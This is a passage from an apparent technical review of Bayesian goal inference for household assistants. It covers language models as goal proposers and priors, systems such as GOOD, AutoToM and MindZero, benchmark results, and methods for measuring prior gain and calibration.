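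The algorithm matched people best, including their mistakes, when it used two candidate words. In one garden-path scenario, both people and the two-word algorithm still gave high weight to "atom" and "custom" after the eighth action, because the earlier moves had suggested those words. With more words, the algorithm tended to recover from such misleading starts, since it proposes new candidates after every action. The proposer alone, by contrast, keeps no record of earlier guesses and followed whatever the latest move suggested.

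In another scenario the word was "chump", and the moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people thought of "chump" only at the twelfth and last action, and so did the two-word algorithm. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability by the tenth, even though its prior also treated "chump" as a rare word, so the delay came from the proposer. More evidence can make up for a listed goal's low prior, but a goal that the proposer rarely names may never be considered.

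The proposer in this study was an n-gram model, a table of which short letter sequences are common, and the prior came from word frequencies, flattened because the raw ones fitted people's guesses poorly. Neither involved a modern language model, so the study provides no evidence about whether such models propose household goals well. It is, however, good evidence for combining a fast proposer with a planner that checks its suggestions.

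### Language models as proposers

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using language models to learn which subgoals go together, such as boiling a kettle and adding tea. Gelpí and colleagues use a language model to generate the hypotheses directly. They argue that the world knowledge encoded in the model lets it produce a few plausible ones without hand-written rules about what is relevant.

The importance weight is harder to compute when the proposer is a language model, because many commercial services don't reveal the probability of the text their models produce. It is harder still if the model reasons before answering, because it could have reached the same goal through many lines of thought. Block Words posed a similar problem, because the proposer could choose any of several towers before completing a word. The researchers divided by the probability of the word given the chosen tower, which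 gives the right weight on average. The same method would work in principle for a model that reasons first, but the individual weights could vary enormously.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) omitted the correction in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* because they lacked access to these probabilities. Their algorithm, thought-tracing, keeps four descriptions of what a person might be thinking. After each event, a language model rewrites every description in light of what the person just did, then rates how likely that action was under each one, on a six-option scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The action therefore counts twice, once when the model fits the descriptions to it and again when the model rates its likelihood.

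The researchers tested thought-tracing on benchmarks including the household benchmark by Jin and colleagues. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, thought-tracing raised accuracy on belief questions for all four models but lowered it on goal questions for all four, from 39.8 to 37.8 percent for GPT-4o and from 42.9 to 27.6 percent for Llama 3.3. With step-by-step reasoning, goal accuracy fell for two models and rose for two. The missing correction may not have caused the drops. The descriptions seem to have been mostly about beliefs, and the researchers had replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters, which removed the everyday associations that make a language model useful as a proposer.

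### GOOD: goals from open-ended dialogue

GOOD infers a person's goals from what they say. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* describes the first version, whose list of goals starts with only a placeholder called the "Unspecified Goal". In each round, the assistant asks a question, the person answers, and the system updates its probabilities, edits its list of goals and acts on the most probable ones.

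The system updates the probabilities by prompting a language model, once for each goal, to role-play a person who has that goal. Each time, it adds up the log probabilities of the words that the real person said. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles, so hearing it raises the probability of cocoa relative to noodles. The system then rescales the results to sum to one. The pseudocode passes no earlier probabilities into the update, so each round appears to start from equal priors, although the language model's prompt does include the conversation so far.

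For the placeholder, the system prompts the language model to role-play a person but doesn't specify a goal. If the person says "I'd like something refreshing", those words may be more probable from this generic speaker than from one who wants cocoa or noodles. The system then uses a language model to propose new goals. It also removes goals that a language model judges irrelevant or that stay in last place for several rounds.

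The system used Llama 3, an open-weight model, because the method needs the probability of words that the language model did not generate. In a separate test of the inference step, the system was given the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and had to pick a paraphrase of it from a list of 20 paraphrases of all the options. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 94.4 percent of the time and the 70-billion-parameter model 88.3 percent. Adding the placeholder to the list reduced these figures only to 93.2 and 86.4 percent. The test is easy, however, because the "utterance" was another wording of the goal itself, and people rarely state their goals so directly.

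In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini played ten shoppers and five people with household tasks. One baseline chose actions from the conversation without tracking goals. Another kept the list of goals but asked a language model which was most likely. GOOD beat the second baseline in both settings. It beat the first only in the shopping task, and only when a language model did the rating. Human raters found no significant difference. Tracking goals probabilistically was thus better than tracking them by direct judgement, but not clearly better than not tracking them.

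### Open-Universe Assistance Games

A later version gives the problem a formal definition. An assistance game is a model of a person and a robot who work toward the same reward, which only the person knows. Designers normally specify the possible rewards in advance. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, instead let the state of the game include a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change:

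state = (environment, {goal 1, goal 2, …})

The rules of the game determine how both parts change from one moment to the next, and the reward is the number of current goals that the environment satisfies. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine it to "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and add "don't buy dairy" when the robot asks about other requirements. Once an item is in the cart, buying it is no longer a goal.

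The new version of GOOD drops the role-play likelihoods. Its language model compares pairs of candidate goal sets and says which is likelier given the conversation. A win adds two points to a set's wins and a loss two points to its losses, while a tie adds one point to both sets' wins or both sets' losses. The system treats the totals as evidence about a win rate, using a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion:

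estimated win rate = (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

It acts on a goal set if this estimate is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. A win rate is not the probability of a goal. A set that wins three comparisons and loses none gets 7/8, or 0.875, with a variance of 0.012, so it passes both thresholds whether the language model rated it slightly or overwhelmingly more likely than its rivals.

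Ma and colleagues tested ten shoppers and four people with household tasks, again simulated, with six runs each. Their baseline chose actions from the full conversation, and a variant of GOOD asked the language model directly for the likeliest goals. The table shows percentage scores from a language-model judge:

| Method | Shopping, GPT-4.1-mini | Shopping, o4-mini | Household, GPT-4.1-mini | Household, o4-mini |
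|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 75.5 | 78.3 | 31.5 | 44.6 |
| GOOD, pairwise comparisons | 80.4 | 82.7 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
| GOOD, direct question | 84.1 | 78.3 | 54.0 | 66.8 |

Human raters, who saw only runs with GPT-4.1-mini, gave the baseline 65 percent and the two variants of GOOD 75 and 77 percent in the shopping task. In the household tasks, the scores were 44, 63 and 62 percent. Since the two variants scored about the same, the benefit seems to come mostly from keeping a list of goals. In the household tasks, the baseline often repeated itself or got stuck as the conversation grew longer, and a short list would help with that even if its probabilities were poor. Nobody measured how often the top goal was correct. Ghose and colleagues used GOOD as a baseline for BALI, their own system for inferring goals from words and actions.

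### When none of the goals fits

An assistant without an "other" hypothesis can miss very strange behaviour. Suppose the person walks straight to the balcony, where they can pick up the watering can, pick up the laundry basket or go back inside, and they pick up the basket. If that action has probability 0.1 under each of the three goals (pasta, tea and plants), the probabilities of the goals don't change. The plants goal stays at 0.77, its probability after two steps, even though none of the goals explains what the person just did.

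With "something else" on the list, the surprise registers. The table uses the earlier prior, with 0.10 in reserve, and treats all three available actions as equally likely under an unlisted goal:

| | Pasta | Tea | Plants | Laundry | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two steps toward the balcony | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.59 | – | 0.23 |
| After picking up the basket | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.39 | – | 0.50 |
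| After adding the laundry to the list | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

For the last row, a language model proposes laundry as a goal. The assistant gives it a prior of 0.03 based only on the starting scene, and takes that probability from the reserve so that the total is still one. The assistant must also score the new goal on all three actions, as the Block Words algorithm does, not just on the one that prompted the proposal. In this example, each action has probability 0.8 under the laundry goal.

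Giving every action equal probability is a crude likelihood for "something else", because it describes someone who moves at random, but a person with an unlisted goal usually acts with purpose. GOOD's generic speaker is more realistic for words, because a language model without a stated goal still favours things that people tend to say. For actions, a designer could sample a few dozen less common goals from a language model and average their likelihoods.

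*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows how to detect a missing goal without adding an extra hypothesis. A person pushes down on a robot arm carrying a cup because they want the cup close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance to the table. A standard method would take the push as evidence for one of the preferences the robot does know. Bobu and colleagues instead infer the rationality parameter β together with the preference. If β is low for every preference, the person's behavior looks nearly random under all of them, which suggests that the true preference isn't on the list.

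Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when a wrong hypothesis explains the behaviour fairly well, because the robot then mistakes a missing preference for slight noise. For example, the person's first two steps toward the balcony are the same ones they would take to water the plants, so β stays high and no goal seems to be missing until they reach for the basket. A longer list of goals makes the problem worse because it is more likely to contain one that fits by accident.

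The remaining choice is when to ask for new proposals. Block Words does so after every action, which helps it recover when early actions suggest the wrong goal, but this would be slow and expensive with a large language model. GOOD does so only when the placeholder becomes the most probable hypothesis. In the kitchen, that would happen only after the person picked up the basket, when "something else" reached 0.50. Thought-tracing resamples when most of the weight falls on a few hypotheses. This is a poor sign that a goal is missing, because the weights are just as concentrated when the assistant is correctly confident that the goal involves the plants.

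A threshold of about 0.2 for "something else" would have prompted new proposals after the first step. A language model might well have suggested the laundry then, and the assistant could have weighed it against the plants before fetching the watering can. Generating proposals early takes some computing time, and most of the new goals will be wrong. The assistant can drop those as long as the proposer can propose them again later, because a permanently removed goal again has a prior of zero.

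## How much ambiguity a language prior removes, and the gains measured in household tasks

A language prior is useful if it assigns more probability to people's actual goals than a uniform prior does. It can also make an assistant more certain without making it more accurate, so a designer needs to measure certainty and accuracy separately.

### Certainty and accuracy

Entropy measures how evenly an assistant spreads its probability over the goals:

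H = −Σ P(goal) × log P(goal)

Three equally probable goals have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The kitchen prior, with 0.70 for pasta, 0.25 for tea and 0.05 for the plants, has an entropy of 1.076 bits, so it removes about 0.51 bits of ambiguity. The reduction would be the same if the probabilities for pasta and the plants were swapped, because entropy depends only on the probabilities the assistant assigns, not on what the person wants.

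The log score measures accuracy by taking the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gave to the true goal, so doubling that probability adds one bit. The log score can improve even when entropy rises. Suppose the person wants to water the plants and takes a step toward the balcony. The language prior raises the probability of that goal from 0.05 to 0.30, which improves the log score by 2.6 bits. Entropy also rises, from 1.08 to 1.46 bits, which means the assistant is less certain even though it is more accurate.

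Some systems treat low entropy as a sign of good inference. AutoToM, the system by Zhang and colleagues in which a language model proposes hypotheses and scores actions, starts with a simple model of the person. It adds hidden variables, such as a goal or a belief, and looks at earlier moments until this quantity is high enough:

utility = −entropy − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

AutoToM's threshold is −0.693, the negative of the entropy of a fair coin toss in natural logarithms. In one example, a monkey damages a florist's roses while she isn't looking, and AutoToM must infer whether she believes they are fresh. The first model gives this a probability of 0.50 and misses the threshold. A second model also includes her goal and her action, arranging the roses in a bouquet. It gives a probability of 0.97, and AutoToM stops with the right answer.

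A probability of 0.97 for the wrong answer would have had the same utility. A designer who used this rule to choose between priors after the step toward the balcony would select the uniform prior, whose posterior has an entropy of 0.92 bits. The designer would make this choice even in a household where the language prior was exactly right.

Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of AutoToM with part of the search for a better model switched off. Across five benchmarks, the full search was the most accurate, at 80.9 percent against 68.7 to 78.0 percent for the restricted versions. On the household benchmark, however, three of the four restricted versions did slightly better than the full search, and the best scored 79.8 percent against 75.5.

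### The expected gain over a uniform prior

Let p(goal) be how often people in a given situation really have each goal, q(goal) the language prior, and K the number of goals on the list. A uniform prior gives each goal 1/K. When a particular goal is the true one, the language prior's log score is better by log q(goal) − log(1/K), which equals log q(goal) + log K. Averaging this over the true frequencies gives the expected gain:

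expected gain = log K + Σ p(goal) × log q(goal)

The sum splits into two parts, which separate what there is to know from what the language model gets wrong:

expected gain = log K − H(p) − D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the true frequencies. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(goal) × log(p(goal)/q(goal)), which is zero if the language prior matches the true frequencies and positive otherwise. No prior can gain more than log K − H(p), and errors in the prior reduce the gain by D(p‖q).

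In the kitchen, the language prior gains 1.07 bits on evenings when the person wants pasta, but loses 0.42 bits when they want tea and 2.74 bits when they want to water the plants. If the prior matches the true frequencies, it gains an average of 0.51 bits.

Now suppose the true frequencies are 0.3 for pasta, 0.3 for tea and 0.4 for the plants. These are so nearly equal that a perfect prior would gain only 0.01 bits over a uniform one. The language prior's divergence from the true frequencies is 0.91 bits, so it loses about 0.90 bits relative to the uniform prior. This loss can't be detected from the reduction in entropy, which is 0.51 bits in both households.

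The largest penalties come from goals that the prior nearly rules out, but a moderately wrong prior can still be better than a uniform one. Suppose pasta remains 2.8 times as common as tea, but the person waters the plants more often than the language prior predicts. The language prior does better than the uniform one until watering the plants accounts for about 20 percent of evenings, four times the language prior's estimate.

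The average probability of the true goal, which the CLIPS evaluation reported, is much less sensitive to these errors. It is 0.333 with a uniform prior, and with the language prior it is 0.555 if the prior is right and 0.305 in the household that often waters its plants. By this measure, the language prior seems only slightly worse than the uniform prior in that household, because giving the true goal a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.10 barely lowers the average, though it changes the log score by a full bit.

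The possible gain also depends on the number of candidate goals. The limit is 1 bit for two goals, 2 bits for four, and 9.7 bits for the 807 possible words in the largest Block Words scenario. A prior can therefore contribute little on benchmarks with two-option questions, even though a household assistant that has to consider hundreds of possible goals might depend on it heavily.

### Why the gain shrinks as the person acts

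Actions reveal some of what a good prior already contains. If most people in the kitchen are there to cook, most of them will walk toward the stove, and an assistant with a uniform prior will learn from watching that they are probably cooking. The remaining gain after a sequence of actions is:

gain after actions = initial gain − average of log [P_q(actions) / P_u(actions)]

Here P_q(actions) is the probability of the whole sequence under the language prior, which is the sum of q(goal) × P(actions | goal) over all goals. P_u(actions) is the same sum with the uniform prior. The average is over the actions people actually take. If the language prior matches the true goal frequencies, the average is never negative and never falls as the sequence gets longer, so the gain never grows.

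The table applies this to the kitchen. Its values are averages over every direction the person might step, including the wrong ones, using the same likelihoods as before at each step.

| Observed so far | Gain if the prior is right (bits) | Gain if the true frequencies are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or fetching water | 0.51 | −0.90 |
| One step | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Two steps | 0.27 | −0.41 |
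| Enough steps to settle whether the goal is the plants | 0.16 | −0.11 |

As the steps reveal whether the person is going to water the plants, the prior probability of that goal matters less. The gain or loss in the last row comes entirely from the odds between pasta and tea, and it remains because these steps don't change those odds.

In the 2023 experiment by Ying and colleagues on communicating agents, the actions alone were nearly enough to identify the goal by the end of an episode, even with a uniform prior, so a better prior could have helped only earlier. An evaluation that scores an assistant only at the end of an episode will therefore miss most of the prior's effect.

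### The most direct test, and its baseline

In *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023) tested language priors in inverse planning to explain how people guess goals in rich surroundings, where nobody gives them a short list of goals. They hypothesized that people rely on goal priors and proposals suited to the context. As stand-ins for that knowledge, they used language models given a description of the context, and found them usefully informative compared with a "structural baseline prior".

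This is the right kind of experiment because it compares a language-model prior with another prior. However, the published account is a one-page conference abstract with no figures, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The language models also supplied both the proposals and the priors, so some of the benefit may have come from proposing the true goal at all. A designer could get that benefit by using a language model for proposals and taking the probabilities from elsewhere. Finally, the aim was to model the knowledge that people use when they judge others, and a prior can match people's expectations and still be wrong about what the person in the kitchen wants.

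The measured gain from a language prior depends as much on the baseline as on the language model. In NIPE, Ying and colleagues used a purely structural baseline, a prior inversely proportional to plan cost. If tea takes 3 minutes, watering the plants 5 and pasta 15, this prior gives tea 0.56, the plants 0.33 and pasta 0.11. If the true frequencies match the kitchen's language prior, the language prior beats the structural one by 1.43 bits, nearly three times its gain over a uniform prior. Most of that margin, 0.92 bits, is the amount by which the structural prior is worse than uniform. The cost-based prior might be better in a gameshow where contestants take the nearest trophy. A uniform prior as a second baseline would make the 2023 result easier to interpret.

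The abstract of Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), describes language models as likelihood functions, which is how CLIPS uses them, and doesn't mention goal priors.

### Answering questions about people in a simulated home

Much of the later evidence comes from MMToM-QA, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues. It contains 134 videos, with written descriptions, of a simulated person searching a home for an everyday object. The person takes an average of 36 actions per video. Half of the 600 two-option questions are about the person's goal, and half are about their beliefs. In one goal question, Mary opens a kitchen cabinet containing a bag of chips, then closes it. The options are that she has been trying to get the chips or a condiment bottle. The bottle is more likely, because she would have taken the chips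 if she wanted them.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50.

| Method | Language model's job | All questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 93.0 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4V | Whole judgement | 44.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | Whole judgement | 44.0 | 32.3 |
| BIP-ALM with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Translation; action likelihood | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | Proposal; likelihoods | 75.5 | 62.3 |
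| Scaled planner with Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | Action likelihood | 81.3 | 76.9 |

BIP-ALM's formula has no goal prior, so the large gap between it and the direct judges isn't evidence for language priors. GPT-4V did worst on questions like the one about Mary, answering 4 percent correctly. Jin and colleagues suspect it assumed that the goal had to be in the container the person opened. That is a mistake about what the action implies, and a better estimate of how often people want chips would not correct it.

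The direct judges in the table are also older models. In a text-only version of the test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 61.5 percent correctly, compared with 48.0 percent for GPT-4. Models from 2026 would probably do better still, so the gaps in the table do not show how much inverse planning would add today.

The last row of the table comes from Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*. They wanted to use a very large language model for the action likelihood without the expense of fine-tuning it. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on simulated household behaviour instead, and used the change in its probabilities to adjust the large model:

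P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, tuned(action) / P_small, untuned(action)

If tuning doubles the small model's probability for an action, the large model's probability for that action also doubles before rescaling. The resulting system beat BIP-ALM by 4.6 percentage points.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the world knowledge in large models. That part may not come from knowledge of what people usually want, because the system's formula again has no goal prior. The results also suggest that tuning helped more than model size. Without tuning, accuracy rose only from 65.2 percent with the 8-billion-parameter model to 69.4 percent with the 405-billion-parameter one. Tuning the small model by itself raised accuracy to 75.7 percent.

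On goal questions, the adjustment raised the largest model's accuracy by about 17 points. Roughly four-fifths of that gain came from one type of question, in which someone opens a container and closes it without taking anything. Accuracy on those rose from 21 to about 76 percent. The small model had evidently learned about actions, specifically how people in the simulator search for things.

AutoToM's improvement over GPT-4o, the language model it uses, likewise comes from the whole procedure. Zhang and colleagues varied which hypotheses, variables and moments AutoToM considered, but none of their five variants used a different goal prior.

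MMToM-QA would be a poor place to test a language prior even if someone ran that comparison. A program generated the activities and then chose the two options to fit each type of question. If the options are equally often correct, log K − H(p) is zero, so a prior cannot help and may hurt. Jin and colleagues also tested BIP-ALM on 120 questions about an avatar controlled by real people, which is a better test of the action likelihood. But they assigned those people their goals, so the test doesn't show which goals people choose for themselves.

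### Helping while the person acts

In question-answering benchmarks, the action stops while the model answers. A useful household assistant has to update its estimate of the person's goal as the person moves. An early advantage from a prior should matter most in this setting.

MindZero, by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, has an explicit place for a language prior. It trains a small language model that accepts images to watch someone and state several possible goals with their probabilities. Nobody has to label the true goals for this training. The model instead receives a reward based on how well its goals explain the observed actions:

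reward = Σ q(goal) × log [P(actions | goal) × P(goal)] − Σ q(goal) × log q(goal)

In this formula, q(goal) is the probability the model outputs for a goal after seeing the actions. For a given list of goals, the reward is highest when q equals the posterior. The last term is the entropy of q. Without it, the reward would be highest when q put all its probability on the single best goal.

The prior P(goal) can be uniform or come from hand-written rules or a language model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues use a uniform prior in their gridworld, where a person brings two coloured blocks together. For households, they suggest that some goals should have a low prior, such as putting food in a dishwasher or laying a table with badly mismatched numbers of plates and cutlery.

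A prior of this kind removes absurd goals, which is easier than judging how often people want tea but can still help a lot. If 10 of the 20 goals on a list are absurd and nobody ever has them, removing them doubles the probability of each remaining goal, a gain of one bit. Removing them is also unlikely to do much harm, since the language model doesn't need accurate frequencies to recognise that nobody wants eight forks and one plate. Ruling out absurd goals may be a large part of what language priors contribute in practice, although a designer should leave even strange goals a small probability.

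Training in this way makes the prior harder to correct later. After one step toward the balcony, a MindZero model would receive the highest reward for giving the plants a probability of 0.30 if it was trained with the kitchen's language prior, or 0.80 if it was trained with a uniform prior. The trained model produces its answer in a single pass, with no separate prior to inspect or replace. If the prior was wrong for a particular household, the designer would have to retrain the model or adjust its answers.

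Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested MindZero on answering questions and on live assistance, in both the gridworld and the household environment from NOPA, a 2023 home-assistance project by Puig and colleagues. In the household example, the assistant watches a person pick up plates, works out how many places they are setting, and fetches tableware before being asked. Models trained with MindZero also helped real people in real time. They beat the other methods on every task and were much faster than systems that do inverse planning step by step. These comparisons measure the benefit of the whole training method, in which the action likelihood comes from a planner in the gridworld and from a language model in the household.

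In the building experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot assigned a prior probability of 0.25 to each of four pictures the person might have of the finished structure. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, supplied the action likelihood.

| Robot | Average steps | Average trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 |
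| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 |

The average trust score before the experiment was 68.6. The third robot's step count understates its problems, because four of the five participants gave up on it. The useful comparison is between the first two rows, since those robots differed only in whether they received the estimate of the person's goal. Goal inference saved 1.2 steps on average, which is encouraging but uncertain with five participants. The gain can't come from a language prior, because the prior was uniform.

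Everyday knowledge would not have helped the robot. The researchers assigned three of the four pictures at random and never used the fourth. Knowing this would have given the robot 0.42 bits of information before its partner's first move, but the robot could not have learned from ordinary text which arrangement of coloured pieces the researchers had left out.

### Shared control and household routines

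In shared control, a person steers a robot remotely and the robot takes over part of the work. *I See What You Want* (2026) presents a vision-language model that writes a description of the person's task, based on the images from their steering so far and the actions already completed. When the robot takes over, a second model, which turns images and written instructions into robot movements, receives this description as its instruction, so the person never has to say what they want. *Casper* (2025) also uses vision-language models to infer the intentions of someone steering a robot.

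The model in *I See What You Want* is a direct judge, trained on examples that pair short actions with the larger tasks they served. If those examples contain more table-setting than plant-watering, the imbalance may act as a prior, but a designer can't inspect that prior or measure its effect separately. The robot also receives one description with no probabilities, so a designer can't calculate a log score. A success rate would show how often the robot did the right thing, but not whether it relied on the person's movements or on which tasks were common.

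Household routines are a more direct source of base rates. GLOBE, the system in *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026), predicts which objects someone will use next. It learns the person's routine with a Markov model, which records how often one event follows another, and uses a language model's reasoning to handle uncertainty. On simulated routines, including a version in which pets and toddlers move things, it performed about as well as the best existing methods, was more robust, and needed fewer resources to train. Counts of events in the household supply the base rates here, and the language model has a supporting role.

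Counts like these are a serious alternative to a language prior, at least for goals that recur. Suppose the kitchen assistant learns the true goal every evening for two weeks, adds one to each goal's count, and uses the proportions as its prior. If the true frequencies are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, that prior will on average diverge from them by less than 0.1 bits. A language prior would have to be very accurate to do as well. The language prior would help most on the first evenings in a new home or with a guest, and in situations too rare to count, such as someone coming into the kitchen at three in the morning.

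### The missing comparison

None of these household and shared-control results compares a uniform prior with a language prior while keeping the action likelihood the same. That comparison would isolate the prior's effect, and it is simple to run in any system that calculates the prior and the likelihood separately. In BIP-ALM, it would mean multiplying the final odds by the language model's prior odds for the two goals. LAIP, Gelpí and colleagues' system, already has both kinds of prior.

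*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) illustrates the full design, although it involves no language model. It combined three goal priors with five likelihoods to predict how people judge what someone is trying to do. One prior was uniform, one favoured easy goals, and one came from data on how people solved the problems themselves. The prior that favoured easy goals did best overall when paired with a likelihood that assumes people plan as they go, and the prior based on data did about as well. Changing the likelihood affected the results more than changing the prior.

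This should make designers cautious about attributing a whole system's success to its prior. But it is weak evidence about kitchen tasks, because the experiment measured agreement with human judgements, and the goals in a problem-solving task have few everyday associations for a prior to use.

A household version would need recordings of people pursuing goals they chose themselves, with the true goal confirmed afterwards. The researchers would fix the list of goals and the action likelihood, then run the same recordings with a uniform prior, a language prior and a prior based on the household's own frequencies. They would report the log score before the first action and after each action. The frequency-based prior's improvement over the uniform prior would show how much a better prior could help, and the gap between the language prior and the frequency-based prior would show how much the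 language model got wrong. For requests, the hardest level of HandMeThat v2 could serve the same purpose if its preferences came from real people.

The experiment should also include a shuffled prior, which keeps the language model's probabilities but assigns them to the goals at random. A shuffled kitchen prior has the same entropy as the original and loses 0.69 bits on average, whatever the true frequencies are. If the language prior did no better than its shuffled version, it would be making the inference more confident without adding information about which goals are more likely.

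Such a study would not need to be very large. If the kitchen prior is right, the gain averages 0.51 bits per evening, with a standard deviation of about 0.98 bits. A hundred independent evenings would be enough to estimate the average gain to within about 0.2 bits with 95 percent confidence. With only five evenings, the margin of error would be roughly 0.9 bits, too wide to tell a useful prior from a harmful one.

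## Whether language-model goal probabilities are calibrated

A goal prior is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people have those goals, but this definition doesn't specify whose goals to count. The designer of a kitchen assistant could count the goals of everyone in similar kitchens, or only those of the person the assistant serves. Many evaluations instead compare the system's probabilities with observers' guesses about the person's goal.

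### Whose goals the prior should match

Suppose there are two equally common types of household, with these goal frequencies in the evening:

| | Pasta | Tea | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Second type | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Both together | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

In the kitchen example, the language prior exactly matches how often each goal occurs across the population, but it is wrong for every household. It assigns pasta 2.8 times the probability of tea, although people in the second type of household make the two about equally often. A better language model wouldn't help, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two types of household. The assistant has to learn the person's habits, either from a description or by counting how often they make each item.

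Even when a prompt describes the person, the model may adjust for the wrong things. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the characteristics of 4,307 respondents to the American Time Use Survey and asked how they would divide their day. In the survey, Black respondents spent more time on leisure, relative to a leftover category of other activities, than white respondents did. All five models' answers leaned slightly the other way. The models also misjudged the effect of living with a spouse, possibly because the printed prompt template doesn't mention marital status. The prompt told the models to maximise happiness, so they weren't simply predicting what such people do.

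Observers' judgements about people's goals are a different standard from the goals people actually have. Observers might guess on 70 percent of evenings that someone has come to the kitchen to make pasta, because evening suggests dinner, even though most recorded visits are for tea. A language-model prior could match those guesses perfectly and still be badly wrong about the visits.

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people to rate the likelihood of 210 everyday inferences from 0 to 100, for example that traffic was worse than usual after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference. When new participants rated 30 of the inferences, the average ratings correlated with the originals at 0.98. People evidently share these expectations, but nobody checked how often the inferences are true.

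Ratings from eight reasoning models agreed with people's ratings for very likely and very unlikely inferences but were rarely in the middle of the scale. A goal prior with the same tendency would assign probabilities too close to 0 or 1 to goals that people pursue about half the time.

Evaluations of inverse planning usually report a correlation with observers' ratings, which can't detect this kind of error. Averaging the kitchen prior of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 with a uniform prior gives 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The two priors correlate perfectly with each other, but at most one can be calibrated.

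The right comparison for a language model's goal probabilities depends on their use. Researchers modelling how people infer each other's goals should compare them with observers' judgements. An assistant's probabilities should match how often the person it helps has each goal, and population frequencies are a reasonable substitute until there is enough data about that person.

### How to measure calibration

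To test a goal prior, researchers need episodes in which they elicited the prior from the starting scene and later confirmed the person's goal. They can then group the stated probabilities, such as those near 0.1 and those near 0.2, and calculate how often the goals in each group were correct. Plotting these frequencies against the stated probabilities gives a reliability curve, which lies on the diagonal if the prior is calibrated. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the frequencies and the stated probabilities, weighted by the number of predictions in each group.

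Checking whether a language model's goal probabilities are calibrated takes a lot of data. With 95 percent confidence, it takes about 80 independent episodes to check a probability of 0.70 to within 10 percentage points, and about 460 to check a probability of 0.05 to within 2 points. The episodes should also come from many homes and situations, because a hundred evenings with one person provide little evidence about anyone else.

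A good reliability curve doesn't make a prior useful. With three listed goals, one of which is always true, a uniform prior passes automatically, because exactly a third of the goals it rates at 0.33 are true. Researchers therefore also need a score that rewards informative probabilities. The log score does this, and so does the Brier score:

Brier score = Σ (q(goal) − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others, and lower scores are better. The kitchen's language prior has an average score of 0.45 if its probabilities match the true goal frequencies, compared with 0.67 for a uniform prior. In the household where the true frequencies are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the language prior's average score is 0.95, while the uniform prior's is still 0.67.

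The log score and the Brier score differ most when the prior nearly rules out the person's actual goal. Suppose the person wants to water the plants, and the prior gives that goal a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05. The log score falls by 5.6 bits, but the Brier score worsens only from 1.46 to 1.61. The log score is more useful for an assistant that uses Bayes' rule, because it reflects how much evidence the assistant will need to recover from the error.

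### Tests against what people did

There appears to be no published test of a language prior's calibration on household goals that people chose for themselves. The closest test is in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026), which used likes and dislikes of comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site. The researchers gave two small open-weight models between 3 and 72 of a user's earlier reactions and had them predict whether the user would like or dislike the next comment. The researchers calculated the probability of each answer from the token probabilities. The test covered 13,759 reactions from 783 users.

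| Predictor | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of likes in the user's own history | 0.590 | 0.064 | 0.248 |
| Ministral 3, 3 billion parameters | 0.491 | 0.165 | 0.281 |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.536 | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| 3 billion, fine-tuned | 0.709 | 0.009 | 0.188 |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.006 | 0.162 |

These Brier scores count only one of the two outcomes, so always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, which is better than either untuned model scored. The larger untuned model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated. Counting the user's past likes gave better probabilities than either model, which supports counting goals in a household where that is possible.

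Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the calibration error, but it used 57,185 reactions from 3,247 other users, and nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed household goals. Calibration without fine-tuning may also have been unusually poor because the models were small, most comments were in Luxembourgish, and the prompt didn't include the news articles.

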